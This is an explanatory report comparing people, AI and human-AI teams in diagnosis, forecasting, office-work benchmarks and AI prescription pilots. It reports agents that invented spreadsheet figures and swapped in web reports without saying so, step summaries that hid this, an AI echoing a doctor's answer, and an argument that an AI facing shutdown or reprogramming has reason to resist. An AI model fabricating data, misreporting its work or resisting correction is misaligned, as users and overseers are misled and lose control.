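Two recent medical trials did use experts. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, about three-quarters of them kidney specialists, and showed some of the doctors suggestions from GPT-5. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 American doctors with a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed.

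*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) used live questions from Polymarket, where people bet real money on future events. Students and other adults from Berkeley worked in groups of three. Ming scored each person's forecasts by average squared error, on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who always answers "50%" gets 25.

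| Trial | Measure | People alone | Team | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis in the top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | Score for diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Ming | Forecasting error (lower is better) | 14.7 | 13.6 | 5.5 |

The kidney specialists and their colleagues were cautious about changing their answers, even when GPT-5 was right. In 178 cases, the doctor's initial answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctors switched to the right answer in only 85 of them. They were much better at resisting bad advice. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that recognising a correct suggestion may now be a bigger obstacle than the model's accuracy.

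Everett and colleagues designed their system in response to an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than either group of doctors. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory. With the newer system, a better way of working together apparently brought doctors close to the AI's level, but not past it. Everett and colleagues report no significant difference between the teams and the AI alone, whose score they give as 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract.

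In the same trial, doctors could also weaken the team in a less obvious way, by influencing the AI's answer. When the doctor answered first, the AI was supposed to assess the case independently before considering the doctor's opinion, but the transcripts suggested that it often didn't. If the AI adjusts its answer to match the doctor's, the doctor loses the benefit of a second opinion without knowing it.

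The forecasting average combines people who used AI in very different ways. Ming sorted the 42 people with access to AI into three groups. Twenty-four mostly adopted the model's answer and had an average error of 10.4. Nine used the model to confirm what they already thought, and their average error was 31.7. They would have done better by answering "50%" to every question. The other nine questioned the model and looked for events it might have missed. Their average error was 3.8, compared with 4.6 for each of the two best models alone and 3.5 for the market.

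Those nine people are the best evidence in these trials that a team can beat a strong AI. But the sample is small, Ming classified them after watching how they worked, and some may have shared a group. The difference between them and the average AI fell just short of statistical significance. They scored much higher than the other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from another person's perspective. If a larger trial confirms the result, employers could select for these traits. Adding a typical participant to the AI, however, more than doubled its error.

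A wider review of medicine is consistent with the two trials. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care and found that teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

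### Experiments where teams came out ahead

Teams have also beaten AI alone on questions that weren't chosen to be difficult for AI, unlike the programming problems in the study by Luo and colleagues. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone scored 55.5% and GPT-4o alone scored 71%. People working with GPT-4o improved by about 24 points and outperformed GPT-4o alone.

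Copying can't explain all of the improvement. Other participants worked with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model that scored 39% alone, and still improved by about 16 points. People also improved on questions the AI could not solve by itself.

Conversation seems to have made the difference. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. In conversation, a person can ask for a missing step or point out a contradiction. People who adapted their prompts to the information the AI seemed to have got better answers from it, but skill at solving the problems without AI did not predict this.

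It is less clear that the AI needs a person for this. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and later models check their reasoning and try again without being asked. Some of the gain may have come from giving the model another attempt, which an autonomous agent can make without a person.

A similar doubt applies to *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), in which Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues set up markets where people and trading algorithms bet on whether new studies would confirm 30 scientific findings. The mixed markets matched or outperformed algorithm-only markets, except in marketing and education. But the people could read the whole paper behind each finding, while the algorithms saw only 41 features extracted from it, such as its statistics and where it was published. People contributed information that the algorithms lacked, but a current language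 model could read the paper too.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that most experiments give people no chance to learn to work well with AI. It re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that the typical study had a single session, about 30 trials and no practice. Participants usually didn't find out whether their answers were right, so they couldn't learn when the AI was reliable.

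When participants received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, teams outperformed the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who has no way to check it. But the 0.30 estimate is uncertain, and none of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

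Learning might also help teams less than these figures suggest. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow the AI when it was better and there were useful signals to learn from. That corrects under-reliance and brings the team up to the AI's level. To outperform the AI, people have to learn where it fails, and its failures may change with the next model. Feedback is also slower outside the laboratory. Someone applying for a permit may wait weeks for a decision and never learn which paragraph caused the problem.

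Dividing the work is another promising approach. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that when a person and an AI handled different parts of a task, the team did better relative to both people alone and the better of person and AI. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance. This division of work is closer to how an architect would work with an agent on a permit, with the agent drafting and the architect talking to the planning office.

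### When AI models play the people

Two other studies from 2026 often come up in discussions of human-AI teams, but both used AI models in place of people.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models do a task themselves with how well they help a weaker worker, also an AI model, do it. On each of seven work tasks, the assistant wrote guidance and the worker produced the result. A panel of AI judges then compared results without knowing where they came from. On five of the seven tasks, the model that was best at doing the task itself was not the best assistant. On three tasks, the worker did better alone than with any assistant's guidance. On average, only one assistant's guidance was better than none.

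Doing a job well and helping another worker do it well are evidently different abilities, at least when that worker is a model. If developers mainly train models to work alone, autonomous agents could improve faster than teams that use the same models. But human workers can ignore poor guidance or ask what it means, so the results could be quite different for them.

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports 1,482 sessions in which an agent analysed archaeological data, alone or with one or two simulated human colleagues. DeepSeek V3.2 played every part. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.71 alone, 0.68 or 0.69 with one colleague (depending on the colleague's role), and 0.63 with two.

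In one session, the agent had to find the century in which copper first peaked. A simulated data specialist asked for broader evidence, but the agent continued with its own method and chose the ninth century BCE. The correct answer was the thirty-fifth. The specialist's concern was useful, but nothing required the agent to address it.

Kotalwar and colleagues then made the teams write down who knew what and decide which actions needed whose approval. With these rules, teams with two colleagues scored 0.76, clearly better than 0.63 but only slightly better than the agent alone, given a margin of error of about 0.05 on each score. They also needed three times as many messages. Because every participant was the same model with different instructions, the colleagues had no real expertise to add, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether people have good advice to give than about how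 groups waste it.

### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all the experiments with real people used closed questions on a screen. Someone had already gathered the facts, written them down and decided what counted as a right answer. Bentegeac and colleagues note that their written cases lack the fragmentation and noise of real clinical data. A doctor in a clinic also has to work out what to ask. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to this by having doctors hold simulated consultations. The doctors gave a correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without. Benchmarks of whole work projects cover more of a job than sets of questions do, but they are also mostly done on a screen.

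None of these participants had to persuade an official, handle materials or get permission for anything. In a typical experiment based on the café opening, researchers would type out the hygiene inspector's remarks and offer four interpretations, whereas the real owner has to notice that the inspector spent a long time looking at the sink. The experiments therefore show how much human judgement adds once the relevant information is in writing. They provide little evidence about how much people add by finding that information, and none about the value of having a body or legal standing.

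The inclusion rules for a meta-analysis can also leave out the tasks where a team has the clearest advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues needed scores for the person alone and the AI alone, so they excluded tasks that the person or the AI could not do alone. For example, they would have excluded leasing a property if an AI could negotiate the lease but only the owner could sign it.

Other omissions make teams look better than they are. Most experiments score the answer and ignore the time and money spent producing it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors working with AI spent more than ten minutes on each case. Wages and delay can outweigh a small gain in accuracy, as the earlier permit example showed. The AI tested alone was also often a model answering a question without the search tools and repeated attempts available to a current agent.

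In radiology or bail decisions, a rare mistake may do more harm than many ordinary ones. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person could be worth including to catch such mistakes, even if the AI is more accurate on average. The experiments were poorly suited to testing this. Some used as few as 15 images, far too few to reveal a mistake that an AI makes once in a thousand cases.

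## How well do AI agents do office work without people?

In studies from late 2025, AI agents did office work much faster than people but usually worse. By November 2026, the best agent matched a paid freelancer on about two in five projects in a demanding benchmark. It is harder to tell how agents compare with a person and an agent working together, because none of the studies of whole office jobs properly tests people alone, AI alone and the two as a team.

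### People and agents on the same 16 tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 workers from the freelance platform Upwork with four AI agents on the same 16 tasks. Three people did each task. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks included matching invoices, making slides from stock data, writing a job description and designing a company's landing page. A program checked each result at several points, so partial progress counted.

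The agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than people's. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The paper's introduction describes agents as 88.3–96.6% faster, but the higher figure is the reduction in actions, such as clicks and commands, rather than time. An agent can write a whole file in one action, while a person needs many to type it, so taking fewer actions doesn't necessarily mean finishing sooner. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96% less) and $2.39 with Claude (90% less).

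Work that costs little to produce can end up costing a lot if it contains errors that nobody notices. An agent asked to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet couldn't read the pictures, so it made up plausible numbers and didn't say so. Another couldn't extract figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead. Substituting reports this way may do little harm with public documents, but it wouldn't work with a company's private accounts.

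Wang and colleagues also built a tool that turns an agent's actions into a list of readable steps. When an agent invented its data, the list still described a script for extracting data from the receipts. A supervisor who read only the list would have missed the problem. Someone had to compare the spreadsheet with the receipts to catch it, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people who didn't use it, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and fix its output. The workers chose how to use AI, though, and Wang and colleagues suspect that those who delegated everything had less expertise to begin with.

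### Where the 68.7% figure comes from

Articles about human-AI teams often repeat another number from this study, that teams are 68.7% more efficient. It comes from a small demonstration, and Wang and colleagues describe only one of its tasks. Manus had failed a data-analysis task at the first step because it couldn't find the data in the folders. After a person found the files and gave them to it, Manus produced a correct spreadsheet and completed the analysis in 68.7% less time than a person working alone. At that rate, an analysis that takes a person an hour would take about 19 minutes.

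The figure therefore measures only the time saved on one task compared with an unaided person, not quality or an average over the 16 tasks. The team did outperform the agent alone, which had failed, but the person contributed only by finding some files. Giving the agent a description of how people did the task didn't get it past this step, which suggests that it lacked the skill to operate the file system, rather than information about the task. Better agents could soon have that skill.

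### Experts with agents against agents alone

Finding the right files is a large part of the difficulty in a newer benchmark, *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It tests agents on realistic work folders for five jobs, including logistics manager and researcher. The folders contain 20,476 files, some of them outdated drafts. The agent must work out which files each task depends on, about five on average. In one task, it must produce a product strategy based on sales data, product catalogues, delivery records and customer files. An AI judge checks each result against about 19 criteria specific to the task.

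Tang and colleagues tested 28 combinations of AI models and agent software, which connects a model to files and tools and organises its work. On a subset of 100 tasks, 20 experts who were free to use agents met 80.7% of the criteria. The best agent alone, which combined the model GLM-5.1 with the agent software DeepAgent, met 61.0%.

| Criteria met | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
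|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 28 combinations | 51.4% | 46.0% | 35.7% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent (best overall) | 59.2% | 61.9% | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| GLM-5.1 in Hermes (best on easy tasks) | 73.9% | 57.3% | 52.1% | 57.7% |

Tang and colleagues found that most agents did worse on harder tasks, while the scores of the experts and the best agent stayed fairly steady. Harder tasks therefore distinguished weak agents from strong ones more clearly than agents from people.

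Meeting 61% of the criteria also doesn't mean finishing 61% of the work, because a quarter of the criteria concern basics such as a file's name, format and location. The best agent met every criterion on only 16% of tasks, so someone would have had to add to or correct most of its results.

The 20-point gap between the experts and the best agent could come from the experts' judgement or from better use of the tools. Tang and colleagues credit the experts' ability to see how files relate, which is plausible because agents often failed by leaving out important content or reasoning badly about what they had found. But the study didn't test experts without agents, so it can't show how much of the 80.7% they would have achieved unaided.

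Unlike the agents, the experts could also split up a task, ask for a missing section, or try a different agent. Switching agents could make a large difference. On a task that involved reviewing a two-day strategy meeting, GLM-5.1 met 21 of the 25 criteria when it ran in software called OpenClaw but none in DeepAgent, where it did best overall. A person could notice a useless result and try another program without knowing anything about strategy, and a second AI might be able to do the same. A fairer comparison would give the autonomous system several attempts and an AI reviewer, then measure how much an expert still adds.

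The gap may have narrowed since. AnotherWrapper's *Workspace Bench* leaderboard lists a score of 67.7% for the model Qwen3.8 Max in August 2026. That would leave it 13 points behind the experts, although experts using newer agents might also score higher.

### Two studies by companies that sell human work

In November 2025, Upwork and the data company Toloka each published a study in which human help improved AI's work. Both companies sell human work, so they had a commercial interest in this result.

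*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Upwork, tested agents on 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that clients had paid for on its platform. Experienced freelancers turned each job post into 5 to 20 criteria. An agent completed the job only if it met every criterion the freelancers had marked as critical or important. When an agent failed, a freelancer explained what was wrong under each criterion, and the agent tried again.

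| Agent | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after one round of feedback | Success rate of second attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Feedback seems to have raised completion by 11 to 14 percentage points. But Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never let the agents try again without feedback, so part of the gain may come from having a second chance. The last column shows how large that part could be. If all the jobs were equally difficult and success were a matter of luck, GPT-5 would complete 19.6% of the failed jobs on a second attempt without help. With feedback, it completed 19.0%. The failed jobs were probably harder than average, so the freelancers' feedback may well have helped, but the study can't show how much.

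The agents also had few tools and no web access, and Yi and colleagues warn that the results don't represent the best agents of the time. Claude completed 68% of the software jobs without help but only 21% of the administrative ones, even though those were mostly data entry and transcription, which sound routine.

Toloka's *Tendem* (2025) describes a service in which an AI does most of the work while human experts check its plan, take over difficult steps and review the result. Toloka compared the service with ChatGPT Agent and with freelancers on Upwork on 94 tasks, such as collecting business contacts and writing market reports. A reviewer rated each result good, mediocre or bad without knowing where it came from.

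| | Tendem | Freelancers | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | 74.5% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
| Bad results | 8.5% | 21.3% | 36.2% |
| Median time | 16.4 hours | 35 hours | 6 minutes |
| Median price | $32 | $50 | Subscription |
| Average price | $69 | $48 | Subscription |

This three-way comparison isn't a proper test of synergy because the AI working alone was different from the one in the team. Toloka tested Tendem's AI alone on public benchmarks, but not on these 94 tasks. Tendem's lead over ChatGPT Agent could therefore come from its experts, its AI or its automatic checks.

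The freelancers were not a strong comparison group either. Toloka preferred the cheapest applicants with a job-success score above 80%, but accepted promising newcomers too. It didn't tell the freelancers whether to use AI, so some may have worked as human-AI teams. Finally, only one reviewer rated the results for each task.

Even if Tendem's lead is real, the service is the better choice only when the extra chance of success is worth more than the extra cost, as with the permit reviewer. Tendem costs $69.20 on average and produces a good result 34.1 percentage points more often than ChatGPT Agent. If one more task on a ChatGPT subscription costs almost nothing, Tendem is worth its price only when a good result is worth more than $69.20/0.341, or about $203. A client who values a good result at $100 would do better with the agent alone, even before counting the 16-hour wait, but a client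 who would lose thousands from a mistake should pay for the experts. The calculation assumes that anything less than a good result is worthless but harmless. That would be wrong for a market report with invented figures that someone then uses.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses larger projects and a stricter standard. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers who had already completed them for clients, and include videos, product designs, architectural drawings, games and music. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours, which raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

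Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the version a professional delivered. The agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's version, taking the point of view of a reasonable client. The agent passes if a majority think that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects the agent passes. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison and agreed with each other 94.4% of the time.

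Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. This may partly explain why agents score much lower on the Index than on Upwork's benchmark, which uses criteria that someone can check in a minute or two. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of the Upwork jobs but passed only 1.7% of the Index projects, although the Index projects were also much harder.

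In October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%, or about six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reached 2.1%, ChatGPT Agent 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Around 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of the eight minutes required. In some architectural projects, the house looked different from one view to the next. The agents succeeded mostly at audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualisation. The projects that Manus completed were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

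### What the rise to 41.3% shows

Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at a high effort setting. The best agent had gone from passing about six projects to nearly a hundred. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

This is strong evidence that AI's lack of skill is quickly becoming a weaker reason to keep people in this kind of work. The earlier comparisons with teams also look dated, and they are weak evidence of how much a person would add to Fable 5.2. Manus, which needed a person to find its files, was the best agent in the Index at the time, with a score of 2.5%. ChatGPT Agent, which Tendem outperformed by 34 points, scored 1.3%.

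Fable 5.2 still failed on nearly three in five projects, so a person could help. Some of the projects it passed may also have flaws that evaluators missed. Mazeika and colleagues could evaluate the 2025 agents quickly because the agents' errors were often glaring. They expected that as agents improved, evaluation would take longer and evaluators would disagree more often. An evaluator making a brief inspection will notice that a video is only eight seconds long, but could miss a wrong dimension in an otherwise professional drawing.

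The Index doesn't test people working with AI, so a rising score for AI alone doesn't show whether teams are losing their advantage. If it did test teams, the professional's own work would still set the pass mark, so a professional who ignored the agent and spent 30 hours on the project should nearly always pass. A more useful test would limit the person's time, for example to one hour per project, and measure how many more projects pass.

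The projects cost an average of $633 for 28.9 hours of work, or about $22 an hour. If a successful project is worth what the client paid for it, an hour of human help at that rate pays for itself once it raises the pass rate by about 3.5 percentage points. A person could therefore be worth including even if the agent did most of the work and the person corrected only one project in 25. People charge more for riskier work, such as law or structural engineering, so there they would have to contribute more.

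A simpler way to combine people and AI is to try the agent first and hire a freelancer if the result isn't good enough. In 2025, an agent's attempt cost an average of $2.34, and a client might need ten or twenty minutes to check it. If the agent does 41% of projects well enough, and these are as valuable as the rest, the client avoids roughly 41% of the freelancers' fees. Mazeika and colleagues calculate this kind of saving, which they call "autoflation", but their formula leaves out the cost of checking. Clients get far more projects completed this way than with the agent alone, but the freelancers' share of the work shrinks as agents improve.

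### Projects that arrive ready to do

The Index leaves out much of a freelancer's job. Before the agent starts, someone has found the client, agreed a price and settled what the client wants. The professional who completed the project also supplied the brief and the files, and Mazeika and colleagues removed projects that lacked necessary information. The agents had instructions not to ask questions. Under this setup, they never had to find out what specific style a client meant by "something modern", or revise a logo after the client's business partner objected to it.

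Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that requires talking to clients, working in a team or doing anything physical. They left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results, and most legal work, because it involves personal information. Some exclusions didn't help the agents, such as leaving out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. But Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could score 100% on the Index and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they didn't test.

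The other studies have similar gaps. Wang and colleagues left out communication and decision-making. Yi and colleagues rejected jobs that needed substantial follow-up questions, access to a client's accounts or someone's physical presence. Toloka avoided regulated fields such as medical and legal advice. These exclusions make the tests easier to repeat, because giving every agent the same client, colleague or official is difficult. But they also remove most of the situations in which institutions might favour a person.

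An agent in the Index might turn a sketch with measurements into a professional floor plan for someone opening a café. It wouldn't have to measure the room, ask the landlord whether a wall can be removed, or redraw the plan after the fire inspector objects to the exit. Since then, agents running a real shop and a real café have had to deal with suppliers and regulators themselves.

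## What do institutions require that only a person can supply?

Institutions mostly require someone they can hold responsible, and that person doesn't have to do any of the work. A bank must know whose account it is opening, a landlord wants a tenant who is liable for the rent, and a pharmacist needs a licensed prescriber's name on an order. An AI agent can't be the account holder, the tenant or the prescriber, but it can often act in the name of someone who is. When an official has discretion, though, the result depends on how well someone argues the case.

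### Identity and signatures

Banks are legally required to identify their customers, so an AI agent opening a café's bank account would have to show who the customer is. The customer is the café's owner or the owner's company, not the agent, which has no passport or date of birth and wouldn't have them even if it were more capable. If the bank accepted a digital credential showing that the owner had authorised the agent, the owner could prove their identity once and leave the rest to the AI.

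Signing a contract is often even easier for software. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that software already concludes trades and negotiates contracts for people. American rules such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognise these contracts without treating the software as a person. The law treats the software as an extension of its user, so its mistakes bind the user just as a slip of the pen binds the writer.

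An AI agent might accept a lease online on behalf of its owner, who becomes the tenant. The tenant must have legal standing but need not have read the lease. A landlord who insists on meeting the owner and watching them sign can waive that requirement, but if the law requires a witness, the requirement stands until the law changes.

### Why a company is a legal person and an AI isn't

Legal personality is the capacity to have rights and duties of one's own, such as owning property, making contracts and answering for damage in court. Every human has it, and so do companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

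Chesterman explains that legal personality allowed companies and their forerunners to continue when their members changed, and limited the members' risk. Legal theorists still disagree about what a company is. Some see it as shorthand for agreements among people, others as a creation of the state, and others as a body with interests of its own. In practice, the state decides which organisations to recognise as legal persons.

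A state could recognise an AI system as a legal person, as it does a company. Chesterman thinks no state has to, and that none should for now. People make a company's decisions, while an AI's actions may be opaque even to its developers. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. He prefers to make AI systems traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against harm.

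In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue for giving advanced AI some of the rights that companies have, to prevent violent conflict between people and AI. They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Today an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals overlap 40% with the developer's, and a replacement's would overlap 80%, the developer will want to switch it off or reprogram it, which gives the AI a reason to resist.

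Salib and Goldstein propose giving the AI rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Each trade would then leave both sides slightly better off, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason to keep the peace. They reject two simpler remedies. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off, and a promise never to switch it off wouldn't be credible.

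The two positions differ over what companies have in common with AI. Salib and Goldstein regard a company as a non-human agent whose goals may conflict with people's, so the law already has experience with such agents. Chesterman stresses that a company is a group of people. Property rights would partly meet his objection about the car, because an AI with savings could pay damages, but its manufacturer could still make sure it had very little money.

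An AI can run a business without being a legal person. A company can hold the lease, the bank account and the insurance while an agent makes the decisions and an employee signs where necessary. That employee might be free to refuse, or might have been hired to sign whatever the agent sends. The landlord would see the same signature in either case.

### Refusals that only a clinician can make

Legal personality doesn't give an entity a professional licence. A company can own a clinic without being licensed as a doctor, and the law reserves some decisions for licence holders.

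American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), AI and other software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A refusal sent to the treating doctor must include the responsible clinician's name and direct telephone number.

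The law doesn't, however, expressly stop software from approving a request, and another part of the same section lets an insurer's staff who have no clinical licence approve requests. But one sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, so a cautious insurer might keep them involved in approvals too.

Other states have set different limits. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that four states passed similar bills in 2025, and *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists seven more laws. The American Medical Association describes a stricter rule in Texas, which bars automated systems from making even part of a decision to refuse.

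| Law | What software may do | What the law reserves for people |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Help to assess requests, under set conditions | Refusing, delaying or changing care on medical grounds |
| Texas SB 815 | Administrative support and fraud detection | Every part of an adverse decision |
| Iowa HF 2635 | Carry out the initial review | A share in any refusal, delay or downgrade, since AI can't be the only basis |
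| Illinois SB 3114 | Flag claims for review | Making or reviewing each decision to reclassify a claim at a lower rate |

These laws make a person necessary, but they are not evidence that clinicians judge requests more accurately than software. They may protect patients even if the clinician agrees with the software every time. If a clinician's review costs an insurer $60 and the treatment costs $50, the insurer saves money by approving the request without a review. If the insurer does refuse, the patient's doctor can telephone the person responsible. Legislators may value both effects, although neither would count as synergy.

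### Renewals that Utah lets AI authorise

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. Utah has partly waived its own rule for a company called Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company use its AI to "authorize the renewal of a Utah resident’s verified prescription", and the state licensing division promises not to treat this as unlawful practice. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

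A patient confirms their identity and answers a chatbot's questions about their health. The AI checks a national pharmacy database for the original prescription, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a doctor reviews every recommended renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the AI can send renewals directly, and the company checks a 10% sample of cases.

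A doctor's name stays on the prescription in both phases. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes each renewal as approved by a physician "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. The agreement also protects a doctor from state discipline for relying on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber", as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. So in the second phase, a doctor may contribute only a name to most renewals.

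Utah's plan therefore separates the doctor's signature from the doctor's judgement. It removes human involvement in stages, the reverse of the test that Feng and colleagues proposed. If renewals are as safe in the second phase as in the first, patients didn't need the doctor's review, even though the law required the doctor's name. If they are less safe, the review was making renewals safer.

### What the doctors' review changed

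The pilot was still in its first phase in summer 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the results look like this:

- The AI recommended about 720 renewals. Doctors agreed with about 655 and wanted more information on the other 65.
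- A second doctor reviewed those 65 and disagreed with the first in most cases. That left about 22 that neither doctor considered ready to renew.
- The AI passed about 280 requests to a doctor. Doctors thought that about 87 of these escalations were overcautious.

Doctors may have helped more patients by releasing cases the AI had held back than by stopping renewals it had recommended. But a needless delay is usually less serious than an unsafe drug, so the two kinds of correction aren't equally important. Doctronic rated the disagreements it analysed in the first few months as posing anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

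Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, argues that a prescription renewal often needs individual judgement, because a patient may have new side effects or an overdue laboratory test. The pilot gives this some support. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that doctors wanted to see information such as laboratory results before approving the disputed renewals. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the disagreements may therefore reflect which doctor reviewed the case.

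Agreement is also a weak measure of safety. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information the AI had gathered, so they and the AI could both have missed something the patient never mentioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors supported 97% of the recommended renewals. But only cases that the first doctor questioned went to a second, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A second doctor might have objected to some of the cases the first approved.

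Utah has set a higher bar for Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires doctors to agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions, which allows at most four disagreements. If doctors would disagree with 3% of its decisions in the long run, the AI would still have about a 13% chance of passing this stage. It would almost certainly fail the next stage, which requires more than 99% agreement over 1,000 cases, but doctors review those cases only after the prescriptions have been renewed.

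The pilot didn't measure how well doctors renew prescriptions without AI, so it can't show synergy. According to Doctronic's own proposal, doctors often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient, so the AI may be replacing a fairly brief check. The pilot also covers only one narrow kind of casework. A benefits claim, by contrast, can involve missing documents, a disputed address and a household that changes halfway through the application.

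### Who answers for a mistake

A patient harmed by a bad prescription renewal needs someone to sue. Utah requires the companies in its prescription pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure, and patients keep their usual legal remedies. The licensing division's promise not to discipline a named doctor binds only the division, so it wouldn't stop a patient from suing that doctor. Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, notes that courts haven't settled who is liable, mostly because the question hasn't yet come before them.

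Compensation requires money, which a company or an insurer can provide. The obstacle to this is mainly legal, and a clear rule that the company must pay would remove much of it. A doctor also has a licence and a reputation to lose, which may encourage more careful work, but only on cases the doctor sees. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz hopes AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients. Naming a doctor on thousands of renewals they never see would give them more reason to worry about mistakes without making it any easier to correct them.

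### Persuading officials

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, but people got permission for it. The company approached Utah with a proposal and worked closely with the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Zach Boyd, who runs the office, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that his department changes who is allowed to do what "all the time". It can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason, so the company has to keep the regulators' trust.

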